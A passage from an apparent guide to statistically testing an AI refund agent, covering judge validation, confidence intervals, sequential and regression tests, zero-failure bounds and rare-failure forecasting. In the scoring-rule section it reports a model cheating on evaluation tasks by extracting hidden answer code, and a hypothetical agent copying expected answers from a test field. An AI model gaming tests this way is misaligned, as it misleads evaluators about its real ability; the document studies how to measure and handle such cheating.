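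A vendor that changes the agent's model therefore has to measure the judge again. If the new model writes more persuasive emails and the judge now passes 60% of its bad runs, the same 90% pass rate would mean a success rate of (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ 0.38 = 79%.

### Missed violations when failures are rare

R3 allows the agent to disclose another customer's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. Suppose the vendor's tests support an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of conversations in which the grader finds a disclosure (a later section explains such bounds). If the grader finds only 80% of disclosures, the bound on actual disclosures is 0.1% ÷ 0.8 = 0.125%, so the vendor hasn't shown that the agent meets R3. At 20,000 conversations a month, the bound is 25 disclosures, while R3 allows 20.

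False alarms matter as well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version of the correction for failure rates:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would raise about 200 false alarms a month, ten times the number of disclosures R3 allows. Employees can read the flagged conversations and dismiss the false alarms, but they don't see the violations the grader missed. Misses may also be more common than false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers.

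To estimate the detection rate, the vendor needs examples of disclosures. A sample of 100 ordinary conversations will probably contain none, so the vendor can write some and count how many the grader finds. If the grader finds 16 out of 20, its true detection rate could be as low as 58%, which would raise the bound on disclosures to 0.17%. Without this test, a result of zero violations could mean that the grader can't detect one, as with the release check that Zhang and colleagues studied.

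### Validating a judge on human-labelled runs

A vendor that wants to rely on a language model as judge can validate it in six steps:

1. Two people who know the refund policy grade the same runs separately, with access to the payments database and without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the vendor should rewrite the requirement before going on.
2. The vendor collects enough bad runs. If the agent succeeds 86% of the time, 100 random runs will include only about 14 bad ones. Customer complaints and older versions of the agent can supply more. Employees can also edit good runs to make them wrong, though these mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.
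3. The vendor uses half of the labelled runs to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to measure its error rates. A judge will look better than it is on the runs that people used to tune it.
4. The vendor reports the judge's pass rates on good and bad runs separately, with an interval for each. Overall agreement can hide a poor judge. If 86% of runs are good, the judge in the example agrees with people on 93% of runs, even though it passes 40% of the bad ones.
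5. The vendor makes copies of some runs with longer or warmer emails, or with an invented reference to the finance team, and checks that the verdicts stay the same.
6. The vendor repeats the measurement when the agent's model, the judge or the judge's instructions change.

This takes a lot of human grading, and the vendor may be better off without the judge. With the same number of human labels, the vendor could either measure the judge's errors and then let it grade as many runs as the vendor likes, or have people grade a random sample of the agent's runs and use their results directly. Lee and colleagues compared these two options. If an agent succeeds 86% of the time, the judge gives the more precise estimate only if it is right on about 91% of both good and bad runs (or has a similarly good combination of the two rates). None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between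 chatbot answers was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The refund agent's judge falls well short, so the vendor would learn more about R2 by having employees grade randomly chosen runs.

A vendor that has both human grades and a judge's verdicts can combine them with a method called PPI++. It starts from the average human grade and adjusts it using the verdicts, giving them less weight when they predict the human grades poorly. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with poor judges.

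## Repeating tests and deciding pass, fail or inconclusive

R2 requires the refund agent to resolve at least 85% of eligible requests correctly, shown at 95% confidence. Suppose the vendor has employees grade the runs, to avoid a language-model judge's errors, and the agent gets 90% of the requests right. Over 200 runs, that result is just enough to show that the agent meets R2, provided each run used a different request. The same result over 50 runs is not enough.

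### From a pass rate to a verdict

The vendor can decide on R2 in five steps:

1. Before the first run, it writes down the number of runs, the grader, the formula for the confidence interval, and how it will score runs that crash or go wrong in unusual ways.
2. It draws that many requests at random from last quarter's qualifying requests and runs the agent once on each, resetting the order database every time.
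3. The employees grade every run, and the vendor divides the number of successes by the number of runs.
4. The vendor calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.
5. The agent passes if the whole interval lies at or above 85% and fails if the whole interval lies below 85%. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Bhardwaj uses this three-way rule in *AgentAssay*, together with a formula called the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p over n runs, the two ends of the interval are:

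[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the expression in brackets is 0.9096 ± 0.0427 and the divisor is 1.0192, so the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%. The same success rate leads to different verdicts at different numbers of runs:

| Successes | Runs | 95% interval | Verdict on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
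| 90 | 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 | 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

With 200 runs, 180 successes is the lowest passing score. The agent fails with 160 or fewer, and anything in between is inconclusive.

An agent whose true rate is exactly 85% would pass this test about 2.5% of the time. R2 allows 5%, so the rule is stricter than it has to be. If the vendor used 1.645 for z instead, 126 successes in 140 runs would be enough. The shop can accept either value if the vendor chose it before testing. The choice of formula can also change the result. Bhardwaj uses the Clopper-Pearson interval instead for his formal guarantees, and for 180 successes in 200 runs this starts at 84.98%, just below 85%, so the result would be inconclusive.

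Good agents will often get an inconclusive result. An agent that truly resolves 90% of requests has about a 56% chance of reaching 180 successes in 200 runs. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the vendor needs about 470 runs. The runs cost 47 euros at ten cents each, but grading them takes 39 hours if an employee spends five minutes on each.

### Repeating a request or adding a new one

The vendor might instead pick 40 requests and run each five times, which also makes 200 runs. These runs are less informative, because runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent has botched a particular gift return four times, a fifth attempt adds little information about how it handles other customers.

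Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every scenario, and 1 if it always succeeds on some scenarios and always fails on the rest. The correlation determines the design effect, the factor by which repeats reduce the value of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation

With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 runs give about as much information as 91 runs on different requests (200 ÷ 2.2). A success rate of 90% gives an interval of 82% to 95%, so the verdict is inconclusive again.

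More repeats can't fully solve the problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an average success rate as:

(variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios ÷ runs per scenario) ÷ number of scenarios

Extra runs shrink only the second term. In the example, the variance between scenarios is 0.027 and the variance within them is 0.063. Even with a million runs of each, the 40 scenarios would be equivalent to only 133 independent runs (40 ÷ 0.3), which is too few to pass R2 with a 90% success rate. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

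The true correlation may well be higher than 0.3. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 runs per task. Their standard errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.5 for Kimi-K3, and the retail tasks alone give similar values. At 0.8, the vendor's 200 runs would provide only as much information as 48 independent runs. The vendor should therefore estimate the correlation from its own runs, or avoid the problem by running each request once.

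Repeating tests is the right choice when a claim concerns a fixed list of scenarios, such as the shop's list of hazards. The distinction goes back to Miller (2024) in the evaluation of language models. Like Miller, *ChatBench* (2025) counts two sources of uncertainty, the choice of questions and the variation in the answers.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should state their statistical model explicitly. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, draws the same distinction as above, between benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. R2 concerns future customers, so it needs generalized accuracy.

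Keller and colleagues also estimate how hard each question is, using a generalized linear mixed model. This often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but their results varied more between questions on one set and more between attempts on the other. A certifier who receives an interval from such a statistical model should ask for its assumptions and for the simpler interval.

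NIST's other document, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent is consistent. This is good advice for claims about consistency, but for R2 alone, one run on each of 470 requests is better than five runs on each of 94.

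### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A vendor that calculates the Wilson interval after 50, 100, 150 and 200 runs, and stops at the first pass to save money, gives a poor agent four chances to pass by luck. This would roughly double the chance that an agent at exactly 85% passes.

Wald's sequential test avoids this problem, even though the tester checks the result after every run. The tester first chooses a good success rate and a bad one, here 85% and 75%, and the risks to accept. Suppose the test may fail a good agent 5% of the time and pass a bad one 10% of the time. The tester then keeps a running score:

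- The score starts at 0.
- Each success changes it by ln(0.75 ÷ 0.85) = −0.125.
- Each failure changes it by ln(0.25 ÷ 0.15) = +0.511.
- The agent passes when the score reaches ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25 or less.
- The agent fails when the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = +2.89 or more.

One failure therefore cancels out about four successes. The test stops with a pass if the first 18 runs all succeed, or with a fail if the first six all fail. It takes about 70 runs on average if the agent's true success rate is either 85% or 75%, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks of error needs 131. For agents with true rates between 75% and 85%, the average rises to as many as about 100 runs, and a single test can take much longer. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, so the vendor should use a new, randomly drawn request for each one.

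Passing this test rules out a success rate of 75%, at the accepted risk of 10%, but it doesn't show that the agent meets R2. An agent that truly resolves 80% of requests would pass about half the time. To test R2 itself, the vendor has to set the bad rate at 85%. With a good rate of 90%, a 5% risk of passing a bad agent and a 10% risk of failing a good one, the test takes about 218 runs on average if the agent is good, compared with 378 for a test with a fixed number of runs.

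Anyone planning a test with *AgentAssay* should recalculate its worked example, in which a good agent passes 90% of runs and a bad one passes 80%. Bhardwaj reports that the fixed test needs 109 runs, and that the sequential test needs 52 if the agent is good and 34 if it is bad. His formulas give about 190 runs for the fixed test and about 54 for the sequential test in both cases. However, the fixed-test formula is meant for comparing two groups of runs. A fixed test of a single agent takes about 102 runs, so the sequential test saves a little under half.

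### Succeeding every time

An agent that resolves 90% of requests has about a 43% chance of resolving eight randomly chosen requests in a row (0.9^8). For repeated attempts at the same task, evaluators use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu credit it to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it with τ-bench. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but not an agent that issues refunds, because a failed first attempt may already have paid the wrong customer.

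If every request is equally hard, an agent with a 90% success rate has a pass^8 of 43%. But suppose the agent always resolves nine kinds of request out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its success rate and pass^8 are then both 90%. The shop would much prefer this agent, since a person could handle the tenth kind. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers also point out that predictable failures are easier to fix than unpredictable ones.

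Li and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time (0.665^20), so most of its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Kimi-K3 had a similar single-run success rate of 57.4%, but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. A vendor that reported only the 89.4% would make it look excellent.

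*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-run success rate to separate consistency from ability. For 20 runs, this ratio is 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3.

The obvious way to estimate pass^k from test runs gives figures that are too high on average. Suppose a scenario succeeded in 9 of 10 runs. Calculating 0.9^8 = 43% treats the observed 90% as if it were exact. The unbiased method asks how likely it is that eight runs picked from these ten are all successes:

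(ways to choose 8 of the 9 successes) ÷ (ways to choose 8 of all 10 runs) = 9 ÷ 45 = 20%

This estimate is very rough for one scenario, so testers average it over many. It also needs at least k runs of each scenario, which gets expensive. Testers can use fewer runs if they assume a particular distribution of success rates across scenarios. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers have used this approach to estimate pass@k, and extends it to other measures. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the assumed distribution is right.

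In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how consistency has changed over time by testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times per task on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

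Consistency remained low for all the models. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well the agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose sharply. The score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and almost not at all on the general-assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

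The consistency score is a poor guide to whether an agent is good enough to use, because a task on which all five runs fail also scores 1. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to about 0. Some of the apparent lack of progress could therefore come from models that now sometimes solve tasks they used to fail. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it rises when the agent's success rates rise. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and used only one set of surrounding code per benchmark. Even so, their results are a good reason not to assume that a newer, more accurate model will be more consistent.

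### Checking whether an update made the agent worse

After changing a program, developers rerun the old tests to find out whether they broke anything. In ordinary software, a new failure in one of these regression tests is usually caused by the change. Huo and colleagues observe that with an agent, developers may be unable to tell a genuine defect from chance. Rerunning each failed test and accepting any later pass makes this worse, because it measures pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With three attempts, a scenario that succeeds half of the time will pass 87.5% of the time.

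Small samples miss large changes. If the old version of the refund agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the new one in 15 of 20, the success rate has apparently fallen by 15 points. But if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in that direction would still arise about 20% of the time. With Bhardwaj's formula for the necessary sample, a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the drop, the vendor needs:

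| True change in success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | 215 |
| From 90% to 85% | 746 |

The cost of repeating tests varies widely between agents. Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex agent on a leading model would cost $25,000 to $75,000, or $5 to $15 each, but his own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

Bhardwaj's rule for the verdict has a flaw that the vendor should avoid. It reports a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least as large as the smallest one that matters (say, 10 points). If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time, and the rule will miss the regression. Bhardwaj claims that the rule catches such regressions at least 90% of the time, but his proof covers only the significance condition.

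A test with few runs will rarely find a significant drop, so finding none is also not enough reason to pass an update. Bhardwaj sensibly requires enough runs before a pass. A more direct method is to calculate a confidence interval for the drop and accept the update only if the whole interval lies below the largest drop the shop would tolerate. If that limit is 5 points, and the shop accepts a 5% risk of passing an update that is 5 points worse, an unchanged agent needs about 620 runs of each version for a 90% chance of passing.

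The vendor should give both versions the same requests, so that an unusually hard sample affects both equally. It should also run them at the same time, because old results may come from a model that the provider has since changed. *GardenBench* (2026) looks for such changes by sending the same prompts to models every day. A daily check with a small set of requests would also help the shop, but would reveal only large drops.

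A series of successful regression tests doesn't show that the agent still meets R2. Five updates that each lower the success rate by 2 points could all pass, and together they would take the agent from 90% to 80%. The vendor therefore needs to repeat the test against 85% from time to time.

### Passing fifty requirements at once

Suppose the shop has 50 requirements like R2, and the vendor plans each test so that an agent that meets the requirement has a 90% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, an agent that meets all 50 requirements will pass 45 of the tests on average, and will pass all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Under Bhardwaj's rule, a set of tests passes only if every test in it passes, so this agent would almost never get an overall pass.

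This puts pressure on the vendor to rerun the tests that didn't pass until they do, which would raise the risk of passing a bad agent. One solution is to use more runs. For a 90% chance of passing all 50 tests, each test needs a 99.8% chance of passing. For a requirement like R2 and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, that takes about 970 runs instead of 470. Another solution is to report the result for each requirement, for example "45 shown, 5 inconclusive", and to retest the five inconclusive ones under a plan written before the first round. The vendor can also save runs by grading one conversation against several requirements, such as the right amount, a truthful email and no disclosure of other customers' data. The tests are then no longer independent, so the 0.5% is not exact.

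Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If the vendor runs 50 independent regression tests on an unchanged agent, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 92% chance of at least one. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction to keep this overall risk at 5%. The correction sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 to count as a regression, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on until one exceeds its limit. These stricter limits mean the vendor will miss more real regressions.

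The shop doesn't need this correction to claim that the agent meets every requirement. If the agent violates even one requirement, it can pass the whole set only by wrongly passing the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time. A list of individual passes needs more care, because if the agent falls just short on ten of the 50 requirements, the list will wrongly show at least one of those ten as passed up to 40% of the time.

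### How a scoring rule can change the result

A confidence interval covers chance variation but not disagreement over what counts as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same surrounding code. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

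| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval for the standard method doesn't include either of the other two figures. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

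The refund agent's test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the vendor's test orders contain a field with the expected refund, which real orders don't have. In 200 runs, the agent calculates the right refund 172 times, gets it wrong 16 times and copies it from this field 12 times. If the vendor counts the 12 copied answers as successes, the rate is 92% and the agent passes R2. If it leaves them out, the rate is 91.5% and the agent still passes. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 86%, with an interval of 80.5% to 90.1%, and the result is inconclusive.

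The vendor can't leave out the 12 runs in which the agent copied the answer from the field, because those may be the requests it found hardest. The vendor should remove the field and rerun all 200 requests, since the field may have helped the agent in other runs too. If it can't repeat the test, it should count the 12 runs as failures and publish all three results.

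## Bounding failures that no test has shown

R3 requires the vendor to show, at 95% confidence, that the refund agent discloses another customer's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. An agent that comfortably meets this limit may disclose nothing during testing, so the vendor has to argue from a series of conversations without a disclosure. A short series is weak evidence, because an agent that discloses data in 1 conversation in 500, twice the limit, still has an 82% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a disclosure.

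### How many clean conversations R3 takes

Suppose the agent discloses data with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The probability that n conversations in a row are clean is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the vendor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing so many clean conversations. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

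upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean conversations give a limit of about 1%, and R3 requires about 3,000. The exact number for R3 is 2,995, which is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) rounded up.

To test R3, the vendor draws 2,995 conversations at random from the population named in the requirement and runs the agent once on each, resetting the database every time. The agent passes if there are no disclosures. If the grader finds only 80% of disclosures, the limit on those it finds has to fall from 0.1% to 0.08%, which takes 3,744 conversations with no disclosure found. The 2,995 runs cost about 300 euros, but employees would need 250 hours to read them at five minutes each. A rule that searches the replies for other customers' names and addresses is much faster, though it would miss a disclosure such as "your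 neighbour has already sent his back".

A single disclosure fails the agent, so even a good agent needs some luck. The vendor can allow for this with a longer test:

| Disclosures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% | 39% |

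The vendor has to choose a row before testing. An agent with half the permitted failure rate would still fail each of the three tests more often than not, so the vendor needs an agent much better than R3 requires.

If the agent fails and the vendor repairs it, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier conversations tested a different agent. If the repairs don't help, an agent that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 conversations has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

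A vendor with only 100 scenarios might run each one 30 times and report 3,000 runs without a failure. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 309 independent runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate is near 1%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. The vendor can't estimate this correlation from runs without failures, because it needs some failures to see whether they cluster by scenario. If the agent always discloses data on some scenarios and never on the rest, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to only 100 independent runs, and the limit is about 3%.

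### One failure in a billion hours

The same arithmetic requires an impractical amount of testing for much smaller failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), mention the best-known example, civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (a figure that formally leaves out software faults). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the limit isn't excessive. But showing at 95% confidence that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the system.

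Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked through a slightly stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once.

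Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a test at a tenth of a second per input would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years for one that receives one input a day. Flight controls resemble the first system, and the refund agent is closer to the second. The vendor can also run thousands of conversations at once, so money limits testing more than time does. If each conversation costs ten cents, supporting a limit of one disclosure in a million conversations takes 300,000 euros' worth of runs without a disclosure, and a limit of one in a billion takes 300 million euros' worth. The shop hardly needs the stricter limit, because at 20,000 conversations a month, one in a million already means one disclosure every four years.

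Another idea is to fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures turn up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This seems at least as likely when the vendor fixes an agent by rewriting its instructions, since a new sentence can affect any conversation.

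The vendor also cannot multiply small failure probabilities together unless the failures are independent. Suppose a second language model checks every reply, and both the agent and the checker fail in 1 conversation in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in one conversation in a million. But if all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of conversations, where each independently fails a tenth of the time, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of conversations, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for separately written versions of a program, and experiments had already shown that such versions fail together more often than independence would imply.

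Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds of another 1,000. Applied to conversations, the formula gives the agent that has just passed R3 about a 13% chance of a whole month without a disclosure (2,995 ÷ 22,995). This shouldn't surprise the shop, since R3 permits about 20 disclosures a month, but a vendor that advertises "no disclosures in 2,995 tests" may lead buyers to expect better odds.

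Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher. Testing can therefore settle some safety questions about a very complex system, provided the failures aren't too rare.

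### Adding what the assessor already knows

The zero-failure bound uses no knowledge of how the agent works, though an assessor usually has some. For example, a reviewer may have read the order lookup code and found that it returns other customers' records only for gift orders. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues object that earlier calculations of the miles of road testing needed ignored this kind of knowledge. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only one or two statements about the failure rate and the calculation uses the least favourable probability distribution that agrees with them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full distribution over the possible failure rates, which nobody can really justify.

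For example, the assessor might be 75% confident, before any tests, that the agent discloses data in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 with probability 75%, and just above R3's limit of 1 in 1,000 with probability 25%. After n clean conversations, the confidence that the agent meets R3 is therefore at least:

0.75 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.75 × 0.9999^n + 0.25 × 0.999^n)

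This method reaches 95% after 2,050 clean conversations, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure test. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence, 830 are enough. Starting with 50% confidence raises the number to 3,270, which is more than with no prior knowledge. The 95% also has a different meaning in each method. Here it is how strongly the assessor believes the claim, while in the zero-failure test it means that a bad agent passes at most 5% of the time.

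The result is only as reliable as the opening figure, and a vendor will prefer 90% to 50%. A good record with earlier products gives some support for a high figure, but less than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products met their targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, the next one has a (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of meeting its target. For a vendor with three successful agents, this is 80%. The earlier agents also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

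The least favourable distribution depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that a system will get through its next m uses without failing. With the same 75% starting belief and 3,000 clean conversations, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. The worst case for this claim is a 25% chance that the failure rate is about 1 in 2,400, because a much worse agent would probably have failed already and a much better one would rarely fail in the next 1,000. For R3 the worst case lay just above 1 in 1,000, so an assessor can't reuse one cautious distribution for every claim. Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism relative rather than absolute.

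All of these calculations assume independent runs. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that assumption. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. As tests without failures accumulate, confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound rises and then falls. A very long record without failures is unlikely even for a system that fails once in 100,000 demands, so it may instead mean that the tests were all similar and easy or that the grader was missing failures.

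Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system might have no faults, but it may still not reach the target. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence that the system is faultless and 10% confidence that the tests are positively correlated cannot get past 87.5%, however long the testing goes on. A vendor with a perfect record over many thousands of runs should therefore spend some of its effort on checking the grader and varying the scenarios. Work on this approach continues for self-driving cars, where *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines the quality of the operating data.

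### How often the agent will do something new

The vendor's 300 runs for path coverage produced 12 sequences of tool calls that appeared only once. They also allow an estimate of how often the agent will do something that no test has shown. The Good-Turing estimate, which *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses, is simply:

chance that the next run shows a new sequence ≈ sequences seen once ÷ runs

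For the refund agent, this is 12 ÷ 300 = 4%. Each of those 12 runs followed a sequence that none of the other 299 did, so its sequence would have been new even if it had come last. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, given that four sequences appeared twice. If the tests resemble real use, the agent will follow a sequence that nobody has reviewed in about 800 of every 20,000 conversations, which is a month's traffic. Unlike the Chao1 estimate of how many sequences exist, the 4% estimate isn't sensitive to a long list of extremely rare sequences, because even together they hardly ever occur.

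Böhme brought the Good-Turing estimate into software testing with *STADS*. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testing has exposed no error, the estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes one. An error would be new behaviour, and most new behaviour is harmless, so errors must be rarer than new behaviour as a whole.

This works for a crash, which always looks different from normal operation. It doesn't work for R3 if the vendor counts only sequences of tool calls, because the agent can follow the most common sequence, looking up an order, checking the policy and paying the refund, and still put another customer's address in the email. The bound is also weaker than the direct one, since 300 clean runs with a reliable grader already bound the disclosure rate at 1%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for failures that nobody has thought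 to grade. If it is still 4%, the vendor should read more runs before claiming to know what the agent does.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A graded run is marked pass or fail, but two requests that both passed may have very different chances of failing if run again. Jones, Tong and colleagues use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each request in a test set, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

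Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests makes the refund agent disclose data with probability 10^−4, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^−3. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 10^−1.69, or 2%. The vendor could forecast this without having seen any disclosures in normal testing. The forecast uses a theory about the extremes of random samples, similar to the one engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

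Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sizes, the forecasts were this close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast fairly accurately whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

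These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but for R3 a factor of ten separates a comfortable pass from a clear failure. The method gives a forecast without a confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and their largest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000. They tested models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old.

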